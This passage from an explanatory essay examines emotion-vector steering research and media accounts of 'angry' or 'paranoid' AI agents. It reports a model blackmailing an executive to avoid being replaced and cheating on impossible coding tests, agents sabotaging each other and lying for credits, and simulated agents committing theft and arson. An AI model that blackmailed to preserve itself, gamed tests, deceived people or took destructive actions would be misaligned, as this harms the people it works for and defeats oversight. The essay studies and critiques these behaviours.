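Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary by writing prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous. The vectors were also arranged in a familiar way, with anger close to hostility and frustration. The dimension along which they varied most correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the same emotions are. The researchers did not find this arrangement surprising,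 since a much simpler representation of word meanings might show it too.

The researchers next tested whether the vectors were related to the model's stated preferences. The model chose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then measured each vector's activation as the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

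Correlations like these could arise because fraud is a hostile act and the model dislikes fraud. To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers added them to its activations while it read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model chose half the time would rise to about 77 percent with "blissful" and fall to about 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation ($r = 0.85$).

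The vectors influence choices, though steering may work partly by changing how attractive or unpleasant the activity itself seems. The model tended to avoid options that strongly activated the "hostile" vector, so a high reading does not by itself mean that an agent wants to attack someone.

### Desperation, calm and anger

The researchers also steered the model in situations where it might misbehave. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognized too often that it was in a test. In a programming task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest method allowed. It could cheat by exploiting a regularity in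 the test lists. These are the results at a steering strength of 0.05, meaning that the added vector was 5 percent of the typical size of the model's activity:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend only on whether the mood was good or bad.

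Steering slightly towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but steering further made it less common. Blackmail requires holding back the harm while the victim decides, but at high strength Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. An angry tone is a useful bargaining tactic partly because the agent can drop it once it gets what it wants. Steering towards "angry" seems to have changed Alex's plan as well as its tone, which makes it more like the state in Frank's argument about commitment than like that tactic.

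The tone of the text did not reliably reflect the vectors. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model wrote in capitals, and its text included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list task, but its reasoning could read as orderly and composed. An observer judging the agent's state by its language would then have missed the effect.

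The paper calls the overall pattern "functional emotions", meaning expression and behaviour that are modelled on people influenced by an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. It does not claim that the model feels anything.

### Whose anger, and for how long?

The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. They do not themselves track any character's emotional state over time, including that of the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. A person who has just received terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story. The vectors represent the character's emotions during the story and may return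 to representing Claude's own at the end.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They collected dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. The classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent by chance. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form these methods miss.

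The model's attention mechanism also weighs each earlier word when computing the next one. An agent that has been cheated could therefore reactivate "angry" whenever the record of the cheating became relevant, which would look to an observer like a steady grudge. If the anger works this way, deleting the record should end it at once.

The model has one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. It uses both in the same way for a user, the Assistant or two invented people, so it does not seem to have a special set for itself. It learned most of this from predicting human text. The later training that made it an assistant changed how active the vectors were, lowering "spiteful", "playful" and "enthusiastic" and raising "brooding" and "gloomy".

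### Attention, speed and motivation

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that these findings fall short of functional emotion. They don't consider a body or conscious feeling necessary, so they don't object that Claude lacks them. In their view, an emotion involves interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganizing how the whole system works in response. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about the threat and favours some memories over others. Anger makes a person readier to confront someone and more sensitive to broken norms. These changes last for an episode and then fade.

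They give the model partial credit for interpretation, since the vectors respond to context. But they find the consistency of the vectors suspicious, because brain imaging has not found a consistent signature for each human emotion. They suggest that the vectors represent what emotion words mean, rather than being emotional states. This part of the objection seems weaker, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. An average can be computed however much the individual cases differ, so it doesn't show that every instance of anger looks alike inside the model.

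Goldenberg and Gross's second point is harder to answer. They say the vectors affect what the model writes only in the way any other feature of the context does. Each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and they see no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or lasting shift in motivation. They would accept evidence of a sustained reorganization across several parts of the system, whatever the system was made of. They also allow that a group can be afraid if its collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, so a team of agents could in principle meet their standard.

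Sofroniew and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but they answer part of the criticism in their paper. They argue that it may be wrong to require a persistent state from a system that can look up earlier text when needed. They also reject the idea that the vectors are unimportant if the model is "just" simulating a character, because the model carries out its tasks by playing a character, the Assistant.

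Some of the features that Goldenberg and Gross say are absent have not been measured. A model does a fixed amount of computation per word, but it can write more or less reasoning before it acts, which is a kind of decision speed. The weight it gives to each earlier word depends on its internal activity, so adding an emotion vector could well shift its attention towards a threat. This is an open question, which researchers could test with the same model and vectors.

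Others accept a weaker standard. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares "emotion" to "memory". We say that a laptop has a memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it experiences remembering. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a middle position and grants language models a limited functional organization of emotion but not an emotional character. The lack of character matters for rivalry because calling someone envious or vindictive usually describes a lasting disposition as well as a passing state.

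### Reading the vectors during a contest

No published study appears to have measured emotion vectors while agents compete. The closest studies assign or choose emotions and observe how they affect negotiations. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gives agents an emotion through their instructions and explicitly does not treat it as an internal state. Sellers conceded about three times as steeply to angry buyers as to happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains a small language model to choose which emotion to show at each point in a negotiation and how to word it. Both papers study displayed emotion, so they don't show what happens inside an agent that has just lost to a rival.

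A study of that would first have to separate the agent's reaction from its reading of the opponent. An angry message from an opponent will activate the "angry" vector simply because the model is processing it. The experimenter should therefore keep the messages neutral and measure the vectors for the present speaker just before the agent moves. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activity just before a reply predicted the reply's emotional tone much better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

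An experimenter could test for anger by making the agent lose five points in three different ways: the opponent chooses to take them, a random draw forces the opponent to take them, or the agent makes a mistake. If the agent's expectations and later prospects are matched across the three cases, the learning error is the same in each. Appraisal theory predicts that "angry" and "vengeful" will rise most when the opponent had a choice. To test for envy, the experimenter could keep the agent's score at 5 and set the opponent's to 1, 5 or 9. "Envious" should rise with the opponent's lead.

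Researchers should also give the model the same records, described as a game between two strangers. If the vectors rise just as much, they probably reflect the model's understanding of what a player in that position would feel, and are not evidence of a reaction to its own part in the game.

Steering would then show whether the state affects how the agent treats its opponent. The experimenter could add "vengeful" and again measure how many points the agent would give up to take five from its opponent. If that number rose from zero to two, the weight $w$ would have moved from about 0 to about −0.4. Adding "desperate" instead, or a random vector of the same size, would show whether the effect was specific to vengefulness or any disturbance made the agent reckless. The experimenter could also subtract "vengeful" after a real betrayal. If retaliation continued unchanged, it would probably have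 some other cause. The blackmail results are a reason to try several steering strengths.

To address Goldenberg and Gross, the study should measure more than the agent's choice. It could test whether the agent gives more weight to its opponent's past moves, reasons for less time before acting, and becomes harsher towards a third player who did nothing wrong. It should then remove the record of the betrayal and bring the opponent back. If the agent still treated this opponent worse than a stranger, it would have something more lasting than the vectors found so far.

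### Felt experience

These tests could all succeed without showing that losing feels like anything to the agent. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a simple agent that stores each event in memory with an emotional tag. When a new situation resembles an old one, the agent retrieves the tag, combines it with its current needs and uses the result to favour some actions over others. It could hold something like a grudge, because meeting a player who had cheated it would bring back the tag from that event. Yet Borotschnig thinks the design is far too simple to be conscious, and concludes that "affective zombies", which have emotions without experience, are possible in principle. His argument depends on the assumption that such a simple system feels nothing, and he presents the whole account as speculative.

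Birch describes the opposite possibility, that an animal could have valenced experiences, which feel good or bad, without having emotions. Even if Barrett is right that animals without emotion concepts have no emotions, they could still have experiences that feel bad and never interpret them as fear or anger. In a contest, such an animal might feel bad about losing without being angry at the winner or envious of the prize.

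Philosophers also use "valence" to mean representing something as good or bad, consciously or not. A learning error of −3.2 arguably has valence in this sense. That may be part of why "distress" seems a natural name for it, but having valence in this sense is not evidence that the agent feels bad.

Scholars disagree about whether an emotion has to be felt. Birch holds that emotions by their nature involve experience from the subject's own point of view. On this view, a mouse that behaved as if it were afraid but felt nothing would not be afraid, however humans described it. Goldenberg and Gross would count an unfelt state as an emotion if it reorganized processing in the right way. They and Birch could therefore agree about everything that happens inside an agent and still disagree about whether it was angry.

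Asking the agent doesn't help much, since models answer questions about their envy according to the role they are given. Training also changes the answers. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked a model about the possibility of being retired, the version from before assistant training denied having fears about its own existence. The finished version replied that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Neither answer shows whether the model is reporting a feeling or just talking about itself the way it has learned to.

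Anger may matter less than it seems to whether losing could be bad for an agent. According to Birch, most positions in animal ethics base a creature's interests on its capacity to feel good or bad, with or without emotions. Borotschnig has a stricter requirement, that the creature be aware of its own emotional states. On either view, an agent could retaliate furiously without having any interests that losing could harm. On the view Birch describes, an agent could also suffer without ever retaliating.

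## How descriptions of machine motives mislead

People who watch an agent retaliate usually call it angry before anyone has tested its internal workings. They do the same with much simpler things. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a box with a flap that opens and closes. Of the 34 students they asked to write down what happened, only one described the film in almost entirely geometrical terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and many wrote about fights and chases.

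The students could judge the shapes only by their movement. When one shape follows another at a steady distance, a viewer has to supply a motive to see it as chasing the other or being led by it.

In *On Seeing Human*, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors that make people more likely to see human traits in something non-human. People reason from what they know best, themselves and other people, especially when the thing looks or acts human. They want to explain and predict what is around them, so they look for intentions in things that surprise them. People who lack company are also more inclined to find it in pets or gadgets. In a later study, Waytz, Epley and others found that people whose computers broke down more often were more likely to say their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires. Agents built on language models invite the same reaction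 because they write in the first person and often surprise even their designers.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed that very simple machines can give such impressions. One imaginary machine in his book *Vehicles* (1984) has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back. Each sensor drives one wheel, which turns faster when the sensor receives more light. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg calls this vehicle a coward. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle looks aggressive because it swings towards the lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp.

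The two vehicles differ only in where two wires connect. Neither has a memory, so the aggressive vehicle's attack ends when someone switches off the lamp. Braitenberg concluded that inventing a machine with complicated behaviour is much easier than working out what is inside one from its behaviour, and that people who attempt the second task tend to imagine more than is there.

Programmers can mislead themselves when they name the parts of a program. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized researchers who called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could convince themselves or anyone else that it implemented some part of understanding. Hughes and colleagues' envy coefficient does fairly well on this test, because agents with the coefficient destroyed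 a richer agent's apples for no gain, which an observer could notice without knowing the coefficient's name. Barros and colleagues' rivalry score does worse, because part of it rose when it should have fallen.

### Two stories from 2017

In February 2017, the press covered the apple-gathering game from Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Wired*'s British edition reported that DeepMind's AI became "highly aggressive" when it felt that it was going to lose, and the website ScienceAlert described it as aggressive in stressful situations.

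The researchers measured how often agents fired a beam and found that they fired more when apples grew back more slowly. Each agent saw only an image of the nearby grid, with no score in it, so it could not tell whether it was losing. The researchers trained separate agents with scarce and with plentiful apples, so no agent turned aggressive as food ran short.

The journalists added the stress and the fear of losing, but the researchers had supplied some of the vocabulary. They called the firing rate "aggressiveness" and, following a convention in research on social dilemmas, used "greed" and "fear" for two differences between payoffs. Greed is what an agent gains by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of sharing with it. Fear is what it gains by attacking an aggressive opponent instead of ignoring it. If attacking a peaceful opponent pays 5 and sharing pays 4, greed is 1, regardless of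 how any agent behaves.

That summer, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they began talking in their own language. These were Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents, and their messages had drifted away from English. In a widely reprinted exchange, one agent wrote that "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward counted only the value of the items each agent obtained, so nothing kept their messages readable once both networks could change. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the English recognizable.

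Newspapers had reported a routine correction as an emergency. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. If it were, he argued, researchers would be shutting down an AI every time they stopped a program.

### "Paranoid" coding agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude agents that sabotaged each other on a shared machine. TechRadar covered it in *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*. "Turf war" was Anthropic's expression, but the word "paranoid" does not appear in the study. The article also reported that the agents became "increasingly aggressive", although Anthropic had used that phrase for the malware the agents wrote. TechRadar quoted the phrase correctly later in the article.

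The word "paranoid" fits the agents only partly. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, but a paranoid person stays suspicious whatever the evidence, and almost all the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

In another experiment in the same study, models showed the opposite fault and trusted too readily. A listener agent had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, accuracy on the route choice fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic concluded that models lack the scepticism they need around deceptive sources. A reader who knew only that the agents were "paranoid" would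 have predicted too little trust.

Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026) retold the sabotage as a moral tale in which AIs "choose violence" and one of them confesses its sins in a note to its creator. Anthropic reports that agents wrote the apologies in files and notes attached to code while arranging a truce, and mentions no note to a creator. Machine also called the agents in the pricing game "avaricious", although the experimenters had set them to maximize profit. Yet the article includes the remark that there is no reason to think the models bear their creators any ill will.

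### Crime and romance in Emergence World

The most elaborate stories of 2026 came from a simulated town built by the start-up Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town, each with ten language-model agents, which ran for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each supplied all the agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed the four models. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as voting, writing blogs, hugging, punching, stealing credits and setting fire to buildings. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

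Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok town had 183 crimes and went extinct within four days, and that the Claude town was a stable democracy with no crime. The news site SAN counted 683 crimes in the Gemini town and wrote that Grok "chose violence".

Akkil and colleagues count a "crime" each time an agent successfully uses the tool for punching, stealing or arson. Stealing earned an agent credits. Punching was listed in the agents' prompts, along with kissing, flirting and hugging, among the ways to restore a need called Influence, though the prompts then added that physical violence was criminal. Agents were told in the arson tool's description that arson was an extreme criminal act and that they should use the tool only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", so an agent considering arson already had a list of suitable motives.

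The agents' roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor, the "conflict mediator", had instructions to treat complacency as the enemy and to use methods that included physical confrontation. On the first day in the Grok town, another agent punched Anchor, which hit back and announced that it would "punch the complacency out". Flora, whose role included pushing for taxes and penalties, made a threatening remark to Anchor about tax evaders. Much of the apparent anger in these lines paraphrases the agents' instructions.

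The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same roles and tools and committed no crimes. The models clearly responded differently to the same prompt, but it is much less certain that Grok has a violent character. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. But the comparison is uneven, because the Grok agents in the mixed town filled only three of the ten roles, not including Anchor's or Flora's.

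A town's extinction is not evidence of violence. Agents died when they ran out of energy or when the others voted to remove them, and the GPT-5-mini town died out with hardly any crime. Akkil and colleagues do not rank the models because their figures come from one run per town, though they report that repeated runs gave similar results.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* repeated the researchers' explanation that the models had ample time to evolve distinct personality traits. This explanation fits the Gemini town, where crimes accumulated over two weeks, better than the Grok town, where fighting began within hours. The prompt also gave each agent a list of personality traits.

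The Claude town had the most confirmed lies, although SAN called Claude the star student. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' claims against the record of credits and confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The next highest count was 7, in the mixed town. One lie sent to five agents counts as five, so there were fewer separate incidents. In the Gemini town, a language model had flagged 16 messages as deceptive, but the check confirmed only 5. Some of the others were accurate complaints about thefts and fires.

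The romance involved Mira and Flora, two Gemini agents in the mixed town. According to SAN, they tagged each other as romantic partners, set fire to the town hall and other buildings like an "AI Bonnie and Clyde", and parted when Mira voted for its own deletion. Agents could assign each other any of 20 labels, including "romantic partner" and "rival". The prompt urged them, in capital letters, to use physical interactions such as hugging, kissing and flirting. It also required them to end every turn with two or three words for their emotional state, so they would have reported moods whatever happened.

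Emergence AI itself described a breakdown in "relationship stability" and quoted Mira's diary, so the journalists did not invent the story. Akkil and colleagues leave the romance out of their paper. The logs also record the destruction. Mira and Flora committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, although the paper gives two different totals for Flora's arsons, 28 and 56.

Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reported on a September sequel in which researchers exposed agents in seven towns to phishing and misinformation. The agents voted to "kill" another agent, though removal by vote was an ordinary procedure in the first version of the town. They also developed a language that observers found hard to understand. The researchers reported that the agents tried to conceal their activities, but the language is weak evidence of that,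 since Lewis and colleagues' agents developed an unreadable language when they had nothing to hide.

### The errors that follow

Someone who hears that an agent holds a grudge will expect it to keep treating one opponent badly, but whether it does depends on what it remembers. Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents saw only the last round's prices, and a language-model agent normally loses its hostility when it loses the record of the conversation. The agents in Emergence World, however, had permanent memories and notes on each relationship, which the software copied into their prompts every turn under headings such as "Tensions". Their grudges could last for weeks, and an operator might end one by deleting a few lines of text.

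Loose words also suggest the wrong remedies. Calling an agent in Gathering bad-tempered suggests calming it down, when making the apples grow faster would do more to reduce its aggression. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, and it suggests a shared forum where they could agree on rules. An onlooker who called the agents greedy or frantic might not think of that remedy.

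Akkil and colleagues recommend that the software itself should block a dangerous action, because an agent may ignore a prohibition in its prompt. Their own towns relied on prohibitions to prevent punching, theft and arson. An agent could not have burned anything down without the arson tool, however vengeful it was.

The phrase "Grok chose violence" also shifts blame from the designers to the agents by leaving out that the designers listed punching as a way to gain influence. The experimenters likewise created the conflict on Anthropic's shared machine by assigning incompatible tasks. Seemant Sehgal, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that conflict is a "foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act.

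Experiments suggest that wording can affect how people assign responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues considered an AI-generated portrait that sold at auction for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible for the work. Describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how humanlike it seemed and how people divided credit among the humans involved.

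But humanlike wording does not always have an effect. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, randomly assigned 954 people to read humanlike or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. The humanlike descriptions did not make people trust the products more overall. Neither study concerned agents in conflict, so we can only guess how much a word like "paranoid" changes what readers believe about such agents.

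Stories can also distort judgements about welfare. Kate Darling and colleagues (2015) asked people to hit a small robotic insect with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the experimenters had given the robot a name and a history, even though the story changed nothing about the robot. Mira's last message, "See you in the permanent archive", may move readers similarly.

SAN too quickly dismissed the message as probably a side effect of programming. If such an agent did have experiences, they would also result from its programming and training. Mira's words are poor evidence either way. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the simulated events as realized harm to virtual communities and property. But a burning building in Emergence World only closes for four hours, so if the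 simulation harmed anyone, it harmed the agents.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see a precedent for several of these mistakes in attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compares those attempts with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videotapes of a chimpanzee named Nim, for example, he found that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

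Anchor's line about complacency resembles Nim's signs because the prompt had supplied the idea. Emergence AI could test how much the prompt mattered by rerunning the Grok town with neutral roles and an arson tool whose description did not mention revenge. Unlike Terrace, AI researchers can replay an episode hundreds of times with one sentence changed.

### When emotion words help

Avoiding emotion words also has drawbacks. The psychologist Donald Hebb reported in *Emotion in Man and Animal* (1946) that researchers at a chimpanzee laboratory had tried for two years to describe the animals' temperaments without such words. They ended up with an almost endless list of specific acts that had no apparent order. Staff who called one animal shy and another hostile could tell a newcomer how to handle each safely.

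The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that really have them. His main argument is evolutionary: if chimpanzees and people behave alike in similar situations, and their ancestors separated recently, the simplest assumption is that similar processes produce the behaviour. This argument doesn't support calling a pricing agent vengeful, because the agent shares no ancestor with us. Language models are a harder case because, although they share no ancestor with us either, they learned from our writing. That is a reason to expect them to act as people do when the text describes them as desperate or insulted. It is a weaker reason than common descent, because writing records what angry people say and do but doesn't reproduce the bodily processes behind it.

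Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors provides the best evidence that emotion words can be useful. Someone who knew only that a direction in the model's activity stood for "desperate" could have guessed that adding it would lead to more cheating, as it did, whereas a label like "direction 41" would have given no clue. The name also passes McDermott's test, since the experiment could have come out differently. Steering towards "calm" stopped the cheating, so calming an agent is sometimes the right remedy. "Angry" was a less reliable guide, because strong steering towards it made blackmail less common.

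A neutral term can also mislead. Kade, a Claude agent in the mixed town, broke the rules three times in 4,122 actions, while the agent with the same name and role in the Claude town never did. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent takes on the norms of the agents around it. SAN said that Claude copied other agents' thefts in order to survive. But the log shows that Kade stole from Flora twice and threatened it once, all after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each.

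"Retaliation" describes Kade's behaviour better than "drift" because it predicts whom Kade would rob. An agent that had only picked up its neighbours' habits would presumably have stolen from bystanders too. But three acts are very little evidence, and Kade may have robbed Flora just to get the credits.

### Three sentences rewritten

A description is less likely to mislead if it includes the payoff, what the agent could remember and what it did.

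"The agents turned vicious when food ran short" could become: "Agents that trained where apples grew back slowly fired at each other more often than those that trained where apples were plentiful. Agents earned one point for an apple and nothing for a hit, but two hits removed the other agent for a while. During play, each agent responded only to the current image and kept no record of earlier hits."

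"The pricing algorithm took revenge on its competitor" could become "The agent cut its price one round after its competitor did, and both prices mostly recovered within five to seven rounds. The agent's reward was its own profit, and its only input was the previous round's prices."

The sentence "Claude fell into bad company and learned to steal" could become: "After Flora burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole Flora's credits twice. Kade broke no other rules in 4,122 actions. It needed credits to buy the energy that kept it alive. Its prompt included stored memories and notes on its relationships with other agents."
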